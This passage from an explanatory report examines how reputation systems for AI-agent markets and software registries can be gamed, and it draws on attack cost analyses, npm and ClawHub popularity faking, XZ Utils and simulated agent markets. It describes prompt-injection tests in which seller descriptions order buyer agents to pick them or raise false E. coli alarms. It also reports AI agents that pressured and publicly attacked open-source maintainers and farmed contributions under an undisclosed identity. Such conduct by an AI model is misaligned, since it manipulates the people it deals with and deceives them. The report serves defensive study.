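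An attacker can also choose its victims. The largest of the 813 buyers had spent $12,612 in 90 days, and first place on its list costs $291 under the amplified rating. The attack would pay for itself if that position brought a fake provider even 3% of the buyer's spending over the next 90 days. Ramji and colleagues did not estimate how much money a high rank brings in, so their cost figures do not show whether attacks would be profitable.

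In the accuracy figures, a prediction is correct if the buyer paid the provider, even if the provider delivered invented rates. The test also covers only 0.6% of the buyers and about 1% of the money spent in those 90 days. In their introduction, Ramji and colleagues pair an accuracy of 23.6% with an attack cost equal to 20% of the buyers' spending, but these figures come from two different versions of the rating. The more accurate version uses the logarithm of each payment, which reduces the influence of large payments. It may also be cheaper to attack, because an attacker can split its money into small payments that the logarithm barely reduces.

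### What other x402 data say about the test

A separate study, *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), raises doubts about who the buyers are. It examined 136.7 million x402 payments made on the Base network between September 2025 and June 2026, tracing where wallets got their money and whether it returned there. In 21% of the payments, a wallet paid itself or the money circulated in a completely closed group. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets. In one such group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient, which sent 98% of the money back to the wallets' original funder.

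Some of these groups may be legitimate, since a company that manages its customers' agents might well fund all their wallets from one account. The figures also begin six months before Anduin's data. Even so, they suggest that many apparent buyers are wallets in fleets, each run by a single program. If one wallet in a fleet starts paying a new provider and the others follow a week later, Anduin would get credit for predicting what a single program did. Ramji and colleagues removed payments from a wallet to itself, but do not report removing linked wallets.

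Ling and colleagues also found that large recipients share almost no customers. Among the 40 largest, an average pair had 0.36% of their combined payers in common, and most pairs had none. Anduin, however, depends on shared customers. The 813 test buyers had plenty of candidates, but Ramji and colleagues selected those buyers because they later tried another established provider. A more typical x402 buyer may have few co-users, or only co-users from its own fleet.

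The two studies also differ on who pays the fees. Ramji and colleagues assume the attacker pays 1.7 cents per payment. In x402, the facilitator that submits a payment normally covers the fee, and Ling and colleagues estimate these fees at about $355,583 for all 136.7 million payments, or a quarter of a cent each. The $217,539 cost of topping the usage ranking is almost entirely fees, so it could fall to nearly nothing for an attacker whose facilitator pays them.

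This affects Anduin as well, because the version in the table adds the 1.7-cent fee to the weight of every payment. A wallet that makes a hundred payments of a tenth of a cent to the customs service spends 10 cents, but its payments count as $1.80 in the rating. Ramji and colleagues report that the exact fee makes little difference to their results, but they do not consider an attacker who pays no fee. A simple repair is to leave fees out of the weights. Their proof uses only the money paid, and a version of the amplified rating without fees still ranks the right provider first for 22.5% of buyers.

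### How a cheat can avoid the cost

The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the buyer's known providers. But the seller of invented rates might also run a working currency converter that the importer has paid one cent. The seller can then pay the converter any amount from its own wallets, because the money comes back to it. The max-flow rating still lets only one cent of trust through, since nobody can forge the importer's own payment. The summed and amplified ratings, which are more accurate, lose their protection completely after that one-cent purchase, because they add another cent for every additional co-user. A thousand wallets would raise the seller's rating to 10, and the seller would pay only the fees.

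The proof also assumes that honest buyers have never paid the attacker. Ramji and colleagues argue that such a payment would reflect real service. The assumption is reasonable for a provider that was fake from the start, but not for one that serves its customers well for three months and then cancels its data feed. That provider earned its rating from real customers and made a profit while doing so.

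Anduin cannot lower the rating afterwards, because a payment record does not show whether the buyer was satisfied, and it counts defrauded customers' payments in the provider's favour. If the exporter prepays $2,000 for a year of invented rates, that payment becomes the strongest link to the seller and can raise the seller's rating for every buyer who shares a known provider with the exporter. The payment stays in the record for 90 days. Counting the days on which a customer paid, instead of the dollars, would reduce the effect of one large theft. Ramji and colleagues found that this version was also their most accurate, at 25.5%, but they did not calculate what it would cost to attack.

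Finally, the bound treats the attacker's payments as a total loss. A freight seller may need customs data for its own business. If it spends $300 a month on data from the services that its target buyers use, it can spread those purchases over several wallets and gain the influence at no extra cost. An attacker also avoids the loss if it can resell what it buys or arrange a refund from a friendly provider. The $8,259 is therefore the cost to an attacker that has no use for what it buys and cannot recover the money.

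### One payment through AgentValve

Anduin ranks providers but does not limit how much a buyer then spends with the one it picks. AgentValve sets that limit by moving Bazaar's method into a smart contract and replacing the marketplace operator with public rules. Each link between agents has a direction, and its capacity is the amount of trust that one agent extends to the other.

Suppose the importer wants to buy $5 of freight data from a provider it has never used. It trusts the customs service for up to $12, and the customs service trusts the provider for up to $8. Software outside the blockchain, called a pathfinder, proposes the route from the importer through the customs service to the provider. The contract checks that both links exist and that each has at least $5 available, rather than relying on the pathfinder. It then sends the $5 to the provider and reserves $5 on each link in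 a single step, leaving $7 and $3 for other payments.

What the contract reserves is trust, not money. The provider has the $5 immediately, and the importer cannot get it back through AgentValve. The importer's feedback decides what happens to the reserved capacity:

- Positive feedback restores the links to 12 and 8, and creates a direct link of 5 from the importer to the provider.
- Neutral feedback restores the links and adds nothing. The same happens if the importer gives no feedback before a deadline.
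- Negative feedback leaves the links at 7 and 3 permanently.

A complaint therefore also weakens the importer's own connection to the customs service, which did nothing wrong. Post and colleagues see this feature of Bazaar as protection against false complaints. It may also discourage honest ones, much as the fear of retaliation did on eBay.

### How losses stay below 20

In an example from *AgentValve*, two links, each with a capacity of 10, lead from honest agents to a cheat. The cheat creates four more identities and gives the links among its identities capacities of up to 1,000. Any payment from an honest agent to any of these identities must reserve capacity on those first two links. The honest agents' open payments to the group, plus any further payments the contract would accept, therefore cannot total more than 20.

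Reserving capacity is essential when many agents pay at once. If the contract only checked capacity, a hundred buyers could each send $10 through the same link with a capacity of $10 before anyone complained. In simulations with up to 10,000 false identities, exposure stayed at the limit, but it grew with every new identity under a rule that let buyers spend more on providers with more positive feedback. The limit on exposure follows directly from the proof, so the simulations mainly confirm that the mechanism behaves as intended.

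The $20 limit applies to losses at any one moment, not to the total over time. If buyers report every fraud, the two links fall to zero and the cheat gets nothing more. But the importer may not discover that a freight rate was wrong until the carrier's invoice arrives weeks later. By then the deadline has passed, the links have regained their capacity, and the seller may have taken another $20. A longer deadline would give buyers more time, but it would also tie up the trust behind honest payments for longer. *AgentValve* suggests different deadlines for different services and leaves their design to future work.

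If the invented rates look plausible, buyers will leave positive feedback, and the limit will rise with every sale. A provider can also raise the limit by doing honest work first, as in Bazaar. The limit is useful because it ties how much a provider can steal to how much trust buyers have extended. A high average rating in the ERC-8004 registry does not do this.

### Malicious buyers

A cheat can also attack as a buyer by paying for good service and reporting that it was bad. This removes trust links between honest agents and could cut a competitor off from its customers. To reach those links, the buyer first needs a link of its own to an honest agent, which it can get only by paying that agent and leaving positive feedback.

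Suppose the contract allows routes of up to four links. The malicious buyer pays the customs service $5 and praises it, which creates a link of 5. It then sends another $5 through that link and three links between honest agents, and complains. Each of the four links loses 5, so the buyer has spent $10 to destroy 15 of capacity between honest agents. It can do better by sending the second payment to a provider it owns, because it gets that $5 back. The last link then leads to the buyer's own provider, so only two links between honest agents lose capacity, and the buyer destroys 10 for $5.

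In general, if a route can have up to H links, where H is at least 3, each dollar the attacker pays to honest agents can destroy at most H − 2 dollars of trust between them. With H = 10, that is $8. The main proof in *AgentValve* gives a looser limit of H − 1. Like Anduin's bound, this limit is based on what the attacker pays, without subtracting what it gets in return. The customs data may be worth $5 to the buyer, and a refund would return the money but leave the link in place.

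The damage from the lost capacity depends on the shape of the network. To test this, *AgentValve* uses a network of 1,055 owners of ERC-8004 agents, linked by their payments to one another on Ethereum. Removing the most central link disconnected 12% of the pairs that had a route between them, and removing the top fifty disconnected 51%, compared with 6% for fifty random links. In a simulated network with more links per agent, removing 5% of all links by the same method disconnected less than 2% of pairs.

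A malicious buyer can block a route without destroying it. It sends a payment through honest agents to its own provider, leaves no feedback, keeps the capacity reserved until the deadline, and then repeats the process. Shorter routes and limits on open payments from buyers with low trust might help, but AgentValve does not yet include a defence designed for this attack.

### Who appoints the trust roots

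All trust in AgentValve begins with trust roots, which are agents listed in the contract's setup and assumed to be honest in the proofs. A new provider has no incoming links, so it pays a non-refundable fee and automatically receives an equal amount of trust from a root (a link of 5 for $5, for example), as long as the root's budget lasts. A cheat that pays $5 to steal $5 gains nothing, and splitting the fee among forty identities doesn't increase its total trust. Honest newcomers also pay, as with the entry fees that Friedman and Resnick considered. A new buyer can make its first purchase through a root without a record or a fee of this kind.

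The roots have the same role as EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers and create the same risk of capture. A dishonest root could repeatedly pay its own provider, get the money back, and leave positive feedback each time, enlarging its link to that provider while paying only the fees. Every new buyer that made its first purchase through this root would then be exposed to a limit the attacker had set. *AgentValve* does not specify who should choose the roots or how a market could remove one. Anduin avoids this problem for buyers with a payment history, but for new buyers it suggests curated lists, which someone also has to write.

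The roots would probably carry much of the traffic in today's markets, because there are so few other links. In the network of ERC-8004 owners, only 1.8% of pairs are connected by any route. *AgentValve* sampled 100 payments of at most about $12 between connected pairs. The links could not carry 44 of them by any route, and only 50 could go through under generous limits of ten links per route and eight routes per payment. The network also optimistically treats every past transfer as a satisfactory purchase. In a simulated market of 8,192 agents with six outgoing links each, nearly all payments succeeded. The real market may not come to resemble that simulation if x402 customers continue to cluster around single sellers, as Ling and colleagues found.

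### The price of a check

On Ethereum, admitting a payment over a single direct link in AgentValve costs 4 to 21 cents in gas, depending on the gas price. That is 4 to 21 times the median payment in Anduin's data, which is one cent. Positive feedback adds another 1.5 to 7.5 cents. A direct link exists only after an earlier successful purchase, so a first payment has to take an indirect route. Admitting a first payment over four links costs about 7 to 36 cents.

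A cheaper blockchain would help. Admitting a payment over one link takes about three times as much gas as an ordinary token transfer. Ling and colleagues' figures imply that a payment on Base costs a quarter of a cent, so admitting one would cost a little under a cent, which still nearly doubles a one-cent price. Anduin's ratings need no transaction of their own, so they suit small purchases better, even though they do not limit losses.

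The importer could also buy in bulk. If it pays $5 at once for 500 rates over a direct link, admission and feedback on Ethereum together cost 1% to 6% of the price. But it then risks the whole $5 as soon as it pays, instead of one cent at a time.

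## Software registries: faked popularity and patiently earned trust

Anduin and AgentValve can use payments as evidence because each payment costs somebody money. Most open-source software is free, so the registries that distribute it have no payments to examine. npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, shows how often each package (a reusable piece of code) is downloaded. A developer building the importer's agent might need a package that keeps freight rates sorted by date. Several packages do this, and the one with two million downloads a week looks like the safe choice.

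Bloom Security, a security company, estimates from data on dozens of organisations that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and close to 350 on a developer's. According to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026), agents usually install packages without a review of the package or its maintainer, the person responsible for it. Agents may favour popular packages as people do, but this is only a guess, because the estimate does not show how they choose.

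### 370 million downloads and hardly any users

JFrog, another security company, spent six months following an npm operation that it named Equation of Compromise. *Reputation Radar #12* (Reput.io, 2026) summarises the findings. The operators published two dozen packages that looked like maths and finance libraries, which together showed more than 370 million downloads. Almost none of these downloads came from real people. The operators had created throwaway GitHub projects that did nothing except install the packages over and over.

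npm never meant the number to measure trust. An old post on its blog, npm's *numeric precision matters*, calls the statistics "naïve by design". npm counts every package file that it successfully sends, including those it sends to build servers, to mirrors that copy the registry and to robots that download everything for analysis. A busy company's build server may fetch the same package hundreds of times a day for good reasons, so repetition alone does not expose a cheat.

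Attackers may not need their own download farm to inflate a package's download count. Tenable's *Download pumping* describes a case in which attackers published 428 harmless versions of a package within two hours. When they added malicious code three days later, the package already had more than 30,000 downloads. They eventually published 724 versions, which drew about 50,000 downloads. Both totals work out at roughly 70 downloads per version, as one would expect if the same automated systems fetched each new release.

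*Reputation Radar #12* counts the package indexed-btree as part of the operation JFrog reported. The package's name imitates sorted-btree, a real library that does the job the importer's developer needs. Checkmarx, a third security company, examined indexed-btree separately. TecnoAndroid's *indexed-btree* reports that the package reached two million downloads a week, and that its creators also filled a GitHub project with fake changes to simulate real development. A developer who distrusted the download count and checked the project's history would have found more false evidence.

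The malicious code was also hard to catch by testing. In June 2026 GitHub, which owns npm, had announced that npm would block the scripts that packages run during installation unless the user approved them. The indexed-btree package had no such script. Its malicious code was inside the function that stores a value, and ran only when a program called that function with one particular key. It then collected details of the computer and sent them to the operators, and it could fetch further instructions. Until then, the library sorted data as promised, so even an honest user might have recommended it.

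npm no longer offers the packages, but how many real programs ever ran the code is unclear. The download count can't answer that question, because the operators faked it. *Reputation Radar #12* puts the operators' takings at about a quarter of a million euros. That figure is doubtful. Checkmarx found about 109 ETH, Ethereum's own currency, in wallets linked to the operation, and Global Security Mag's *Alerte cybermenaces Checkmarx* warns against assuming that the package earned it.

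### The most popular skill on ClawHub

ClawHub is a registry of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent previously called Clawdbot and then Moltbot. Users give the agent access to their files and accounts, and a skill can contain commands for it to run. In January 2026 Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher, published a skill named "What Would Elon Do?" containing a harmless imitation of a backdoor. He then pushed its download count above 4,000, which made it the most downloaded skill in the registry.

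O'Reilly explained in The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot Moltbot* that this took very little expertise. The registry did not limit how fast downloads could arrive or check whether they came from the same person. By his account, 16 developers in seven countries ran the skill within eight hours, so the displayed count was about 250 times the number of real users. The skill harmed nobody because it only sent a signal back to him, but a criminal could have used the same access to copy passwords or source code.

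The demonstration shows that a stranger could reach first place and that people would then run the stranger's code. It does not isolate the effect of the count, because O'Reilly had no comparison skill with a genuine count, and some of the 16 may have chosen the skill for its name.

Criminals were also using the registry. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills target OpenClaw users* reports 386 malicious skills. After such findings in February 2026, ClawHub began scanning skills and blocking those that the scanners flagged. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that the scanners had let through between February and May. One had a file inflated to a size too large for the scanners to examine. In a later demonstration, Silverfort's *Hijacking trust*, researchers found a different programming mistake that still let anyone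 raise a skill's download count without limit.

### Two years of useful work on XZ Utils

The attacker behind the XZ Utils backdoor had a largely real record. XZ Utils is a free set of file compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, mostly alone and unpaid. Russ Cox, a software engineer, reconstructed what happened next in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

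In October 2021 an account named Jia Tan sent Collin a small, useful patch, and more followed. In spring 2022, several accounts with almost no other history complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should let somebody else help. Collin answered that he had been struggling with his mental health and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. By March 2023 Jia Tan was publishing the project's official releases.

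In February 2024, 28 months after the first patch, Jia Tan added a backdoor. It would have let anyone with a certain secret key run commands on affected servers through SSH, which administrators use to log in remotely. Jia Tan disguised most of the code as test files. The instructions that activated it were in the release archives that Linux distributions use to build the software, but not in the public repository, where other developers would look.

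Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. By then the affected releases had reached testing and development editions of several Linux distributions, but not the stable editions that most servers run. Nobody has shown that the attacker used the backdoor or publicly established who Jia Tan was.

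The complaining accounts were probably false identities, so this attack also involved some faked support. But they only helped Jia Tan gain a promotion that the patches had already made plausible. If Collin had checked the patches again before sharing control, he would have found that they worked.

### Kai Gritun's first days on GitHub

In February 2026 Nolan Lawson, who works for the security company Socket and maintains the PouchDB database, received an email offering help. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) quotes it. The sender called itself Kai Gritun, said it was an autonomous AI agent and claimed at least six accepted contributions to OpenClaw.

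Socket investigated the account, which had been created only on 1 February. Within days it had opened 103 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 95 projects. Maintainers had accepted 23 changes across 22 of those projects, including some widely used development tools. The GitHub profile did not identify Kai Gritun as an AI agent, and Lawson knew only from the email.

Socket found that the contributions were not malicious. Human reviewers had approved them, and they improved the projects' code. Socket still called the activity reputation farming, because it could give the account a convincing history that somebody might later abuse. The activity also has an ordinary explanation. CSO Online reports that Kai Gritun advertised paid help with setting up OpenClaw, and a list of accepted contributions is good advertising. A human freelancer might build the same kind of list, though more slowly.

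Jia Tan spent two years gaining the power to publish releases. Kai Gritun had 23 changes accepted but, as far as anyone has reported, gained no authority over any project. The evidence therefore doesn't show that an agent can now do in a week what Jia Tan did, and most projects would want to know a contributor for much longer before sharing control. But an agent clearly can start building trust in 95 projects at once, then continue wherever a tired maintainer is most grateful for help.

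AI agents can also pressure maintainers, as the complaining accounts did to Collin. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent in a test had used false identities to press a maintainer. In a cruder case outside the laboratory that February, Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib, closed a pull request from an OpenClaw agent, and the agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh saw this as an attempt to force code into the library by attacking his reputation.

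### Checking the record and limiting what it unlocks

A registry can counter faked popularity by checking that the use it counts is real. eBay's original score counted distinct users, and the same rule would have made it much harder for O'Reilly to reach a count of 4,000 from one computer. Counting distinct users would not have been enough on npm, where the operators could present each throwaway project as another user. A registry would have to give more weight to established projects that depend on a package, much as EigenTrust gives more weight to trusted peers. Fake reviews in the ERC-8004 registry pose the same problem, and verifying use is a reasonable answer to both.

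Verifying that people use the software does not protect against someone like Jia Tan. Checking the record would have confirmed that the patches were real, that Collin had accepted them and that people used the result. A more accurate reputation system might even have given Jia Tan access sooner. Maintainers therefore have to limit what contributors with a good record can do, and keep examining the work of people they trust.

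Halborn, a company that sells security reviews for blockchain projects, makes a similar distinction between agents that fake their reputations and "long-con" agents that earn them. It suggests that scores should expire and apply to only one kind of task. Expiry would have made little difference to XZ Utils, because Jia Tan was active until the end. Limiting trust by task is more promising. A contributor with a long record of fixing bugs could keep fixing them, but a second maintainer would still have to approve each release and confirm that the archive matched the public code. Comparing the two could have exposed the instructions that activated the backdoor in XZ Utils, if someone had investigated the difference.

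Finding the second maintainer is difficult. XZ Utils was vulnerable partly because Collin had so little help, and AI agents have since added to the work of people in his position. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that maintainers' inboxes are filling with machine-written security reports that lack detail and describe no real error.

An attacker can also avoid building a reputation by taking over a package that already has one. Databricks, a data company, studied about 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* (2026), only 7% were legitimate packages that attackers had compromised, but these accounted for more than 99% of the downloads. Download counts overstate the number of people affected because they include build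 servers and bots, but the gap is so wide that compromised packages have probably exposed far more users than faked popularity has.

The flaw that Bloom found shows one way to steal earned trust. npm let maintainers name a GitHub project allowed to publish their package, but it recorded only the project's name, not its permanent number. If the maintainer later renamed or deleted the project, a stranger could claim the old name and publish a new version of the package. More than 1,500 packages were exposed, though whether anyone exploited the flaw is unknown. GitHub announced a change in October 2026, and npm now ties the permission to the project's permanent identity after the first successful release. Neither better download counts nor a closer look at the original maintainer would have helped, because the maintainer had done nothing wrong.

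### Vouch and the contributor nobody knows

Mitchell Hashimoto, co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, responded to the flood of AI-written contributions with a system called Vouch. In a February 2026 post, he argued that AI had removed the natural barrier that let projects trust contributors by default. Writing even a poor change used to take some effort and understanding. An agent can now produce a plausible one in minutes, but the maintainer still has to read it.

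A project that adopts Vouch keeps a list of approved people in a plain text file. Willison explains that someone not on the list cannot contribute until an existing contributor vouches for them, which can be as simple as commenting on GitHub. Contributors can also block a user by denouncing them. According to the documentation, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, each project decides who may vouch, on what grounds and with what consequences.

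The main benefit is that creating accounts no longer achieves anything. An operator with forty new agents would need somebody in the project to vouch for each, and the maintainers would not have to read forty pull requests first. The maintainers' judgement replaces EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers, and each project makes its own choice. In a project that used Vouch strictly, Kai Gritun would have had to introduce itself before submitting any code.

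Requiring contributors to be vouched for also burdens honest newcomers. A student who finds a mistake in a library but knows none of its contributors cannot simply send a correction. A project can make this easier by letting people describe their idea in a discussion before anyone vouches for them, but an agent can write a convincing introduction too. Maintainers may then favour people they already know, and some capable newcomers will give up.

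Vouch offers little protection against patient attackers. After a year of good patches, Collin would surely have vouched for Jia Tan, and a denunciation in March 2024 would have come after the backdoor. Treating a vouch as permission to publish releases would also be a mistake, since the person vouching may have read only one small change.

It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* notes that a project can consult other projects' lists, so a newcomer who has proved reliable in one project need not start again in the next. But if one project wrongly denounces a contributor, several others could shut that person out too, and an attacker could enter the group through its most lenient project.

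One developer, rosslazer, has already turned the lists back into a score. *Show HN* describes a program that collects every public Vouch file on GitHub and calculates a weighted total for each user. Vouches count for more if they come from projects with many stars, a mark of approval that any GitHub account can give. The developer plans next to let projects use this data to approve contributors automatically. An agent like Kai Gritun would then need to win over only a few popular projects to gain entry to many others whose maintainers had never looked at its work.

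## Simulated markets: how AI buyers respond to reputation

Faked download counts and reviews work only if buyers respond to them. As on eBay, ordinary sales don't reliably show how much a signal matters, so researchers build simulated markets for AI agents and change one thing at a time.

Microsoft Research released a simulated market called Magentic Marketplace in November 2025. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) describe a version in which 100 AI agents shop for customers and 300 others represent businesses, either Mexican restaurants or home-improvement contractors, and a smaller version with 33 customers and 99 businesses. All the people, businesses and money are fictional. If a customer wants crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music, for example, the customer's agent searches a directory, questions some restaurants, receives offers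 and pays for one.

The researchers score each purchase as

U = V × F − P

where V is what the order is worth to the customer and P is the price. F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. They set V at twice the average price of the requested items. If flautas cost $11 on average, a customer who pays $10 at a suitable restaurant gains $12, and one who pays $10 at a restaurant without live music loses $10. The sum over all customers is the market's consumer welfare.

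When the agents started with the three best-matching businesses, several models, including GPT-4.1, came close to the highest possible welfare. With an ordinary text search, increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced welfare by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (running with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. A gate that reduces a long list to a few suitable sellers could therefore help buyers even if every excluded seller is honest, though it also gives a lot of influence to whoever draws up the shortlist.

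### False awards and injected instructions

Magentic Marketplace has no ratings, so buyers depend on what sellers write about themselves, much as they do with the descriptions in ERC-8004 registration files. Bansal and colleagues tested how easily sellers can exploit this by adding false claims to some businesses' descriptions. The claims included a Michelin listing, 50,000 satisfied customers, and food poisoning at competing restaurants.

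They also tried prompt injection, which hides instructions to the buyer's model in ordinary text. The basic version was an instruction to always choose the business. The aggressive version was an emergency notice accusing competitors of an E. coli outbreak and credit card fraud.

The table combines results from the paper and a shorter account, Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*. The last column is from a separate test of how often buyers accepted the first offer they received.

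| Buyer's model | False awards and popularity | Injected instructions | Accepted the first offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect | 93% |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect | 60% (contractors) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Aggressive version diverted some payments | 87% |
| GPT-4o | Some effect | Diverted all payments | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Clear effect | Diverted all payments | 80% |
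| Qwen3-4B | Clear effect | Diverted all payments | 100% |

(A seventh model, Qwen3-14B, rarely managed to complete a purchase.) Adding reputation scores would probably not have protected the last three models, because an attacker can also inject instructions to ignore the scores.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. A more recent study, *Incumbent Advantage* (June 2026), is less reassuring about false credentials. It tested Claude, GPT and Gemini models as product recommenders. By its measure, claims of authority succeeded 73% of the time, claims of popularity 51%, and warnings of scarcity or loss only about 10% to 12%. An authority claim had the same effect as a rating 0.17 points higher, a 15% price cut or almost twice as many reviews. The 95% confidence interval for the success of authority claims was 98% to 100% for Gemini, 55% to 84% for GPT and 24% to 85% for Claude.

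The difference is probably due partly to the task. The customers in Magentic Marketplace had exact requirements and wanted the lowest price, so a Michelin listing was irrelevant. A recommender without such requirements has more reason to consider prestige. The importer's agent, which cannot check a freight rate before it pays, may be closer to that recommender.

A model's failure to resist manipulation in these tests is stronger evidence than its success, because Bansal and colleagues tried only a handful of fixed texts. A real seller could try hundreds of versions on the same public models and use whichever worked best, so a model that resisted the texts in these tests might not resist the seller's. But a company that deploys a shopping agent might filter the descriptions before its model reads them, which these experiments did not test.

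### The advantage of answering first

Every model that completed purchases reliably favoured the first offer. GPT-4.1 had the weakest preference, but it still chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third only 13% of the time when it hired contractors. Bansal and colleagues reported that responding first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage in most cases.

The samples were small. The percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably represents 15 choices, which is enough to show a strong preference but not to rank the models reliably. If the competing offers were equally good, accepting the first one did the customer no harm, but the same habit leaves the customer worse off when a better offer arrives later.

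In the freight example, it would favour the seller of invented rates, which can reply immediately, while the honest provider has to wait for its brokers' feed. A market could remove this advantage by collecting offers for a few seconds and then showing them all at once, although their order might still matter.

Bansal and colleagues tested listing order separately, with three identical businesses, and found that it had little effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Other experiments have found a large effect. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (October 2026), which measures how much extra an AI shopper will pay because of a marketing cue, reports a strong bias towards options that come first.

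### What a tenth of a star is worth

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, measured how ratings, reviews and position affect AI models' choices in a mock online shop called ACES. Each page shows eight versions of one product, such as staplers or toothpaste, in two rows of four. The researchers created 500 pages for each of eight product types, randomly changing the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges. They asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick a good product for a typical person.

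From these choices they estimated a score U for each product, which adds up the effects of its price, rating and other features. The probability that a model chooses product j is

P(j) = exp(U_j) / Σ exp(U_k)

where the sum covers all eight products. For GPT-4.1, an extra 0.1 in the rating adds 0.83 to a product's score, which multiplies its odds by about 2.3. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9. These improve to 2.3 to 9, or a 20% chance.

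The table shows how other changes affect a product that starts with a 10% chance. The figures for reviews and rows are calculated from the published estimates.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Twice as many reviews | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24% | 20% | 43% |
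| "Sponsored" label | 9% | 8% | 8% |

All three models sensibly favor higher-rated products, which also makes fake reviews worthwhile. Suppose a stapler has 100 reviews that average 4.4 stars. Twenty fake five-star reviews raise the average to 4.5 and the count to 120. By these estimates, the stapler's chance of being chosen rises from 10% to 23% with GPT-4.1, and to 16% or 17% with the other two models.

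The models' response to the badge shows how much the market's operator can influence their choices. Allouah and colleagues assigned the "Overall Pick" badge at random, so it was unrelated to quality, but it still made Gemini more than four times as likely to choose a product.

AI buyers don't always choose the product with the higher rating. In another test, the products were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29% of the time, GPT-4.1 about 15%, and the older GPT-4o 72%.

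The best position also depended on the model. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle ones and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and position still mattered when they received a plain text list instead of a page. Allouah and colleagues did not run the same tests on people, so the results do not show whether AI shoppers choose worse than people do.

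### Sellers that adapt

Allouah and colleagues also tested a seller that responds to its buyers. They gave a model one product's details and every competitor's market share, and asked it to rewrite the product's description without inventing features. A single rewrite raised the product's share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but one raised an iPhone cover's share with Gemini by 23.6 points. A real seller could keep rewriting until it found a description that worked this well.

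The seller might have to start again after a model update. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top one. For the same reason, buyers can't assume that last year's test results apply to the model they use today.

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin used newer models to study a cheat that changes its name. In their May 2026 simulation, twelve sellers and twelve buyers trade used cars over 50 rounds. One program controls up to nine of the sellers and advertises cars in poor condition as better ones. A poor car is worth $5,000 to a buyer, so a buyer who pays $42,500 for one in supposedly mint condition loses $37,500.

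After each purchase, the buyer can vote the seller up or down. The seller's reputation is the share of upvotes among the last ten votes it received. When the reputation of one of the cheat's identities falls below 0.3, the cheat drops that identity and returns under a new name with a reputation of 0.8. The high starting score makes this whitewashing especially rewarding.

The buyers used Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT 5.4. With three false sellers, the cheat took less than 5% of the market's revenue, whichever model the buyers used. With nine false sellers, it took 10% to 17%, with higher shares from the Claude and GPT buyers than from the Gemini buyers. Since the cheat then controlled three quarters of the sellers, the buyers must have avoided many of its cars. They also bid less often, making about 6 bids a round instead of 10.

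Honest sellers kept almost perfect reputations, while those of the cheat's identities dropped to between 0.4 and 0.5. Karten and colleagues found that buyers did not use this gap systematically. The researchers then instructed Gemini buyers to compare each car's price with its claimed condition, check the seller's reputation and look for patterns across listings. With six false sellers, these instructions cut the cheat's share of revenue by about 30%, and buyers went from heavy losses to nearly breaking even.

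The cheat in this simulation follows a fixed rule and changes names only after its reputation has collapsed. A smarter cheat could change names while its reputation is still 0.7, or sell a few good cars before it starts cheating. The simulated cheat also cannot fake reviews, because the twelve buyers are the only reviewers. Losses could therefore be larger in a market with fewer restrictions on attackers.

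*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) found a similar gap between knowing whom to trust and acting on it in repeated negotiations. One participant was secretly working against the others, and the agents' trust scores accurately distinguished it from the cooperative ones. But without guidance on how to use the scores, the agents did not do significantly better than agents that kept no scores.

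### Agents that rate one another

Reputation can also change how sellers behave. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a system called RepuNet in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* ("MASs" are multi-agent systems). They placed 20 agents in three situations where selfishness benefits an agent in the short run. In one, pairs of agents choose whether to cooperate or cheat. In another, residents decide whether to join an energy-saving scheme. In the third, an agent receives an investment and can break its promise about sharing the proceeds.

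After each encounter, RepuNet prompts both agents to describe the other's reputation in words and score it from −1 to 1. The agents then decide whether to meet again. They can also gossip about each other, and listeners judge how credible the gossip is. Most of the tests used GPT-4o mini. The table shows the average cooperation rate in the last five rounds.

| | Cooperate or cheat | Energy saving | Investment |
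|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

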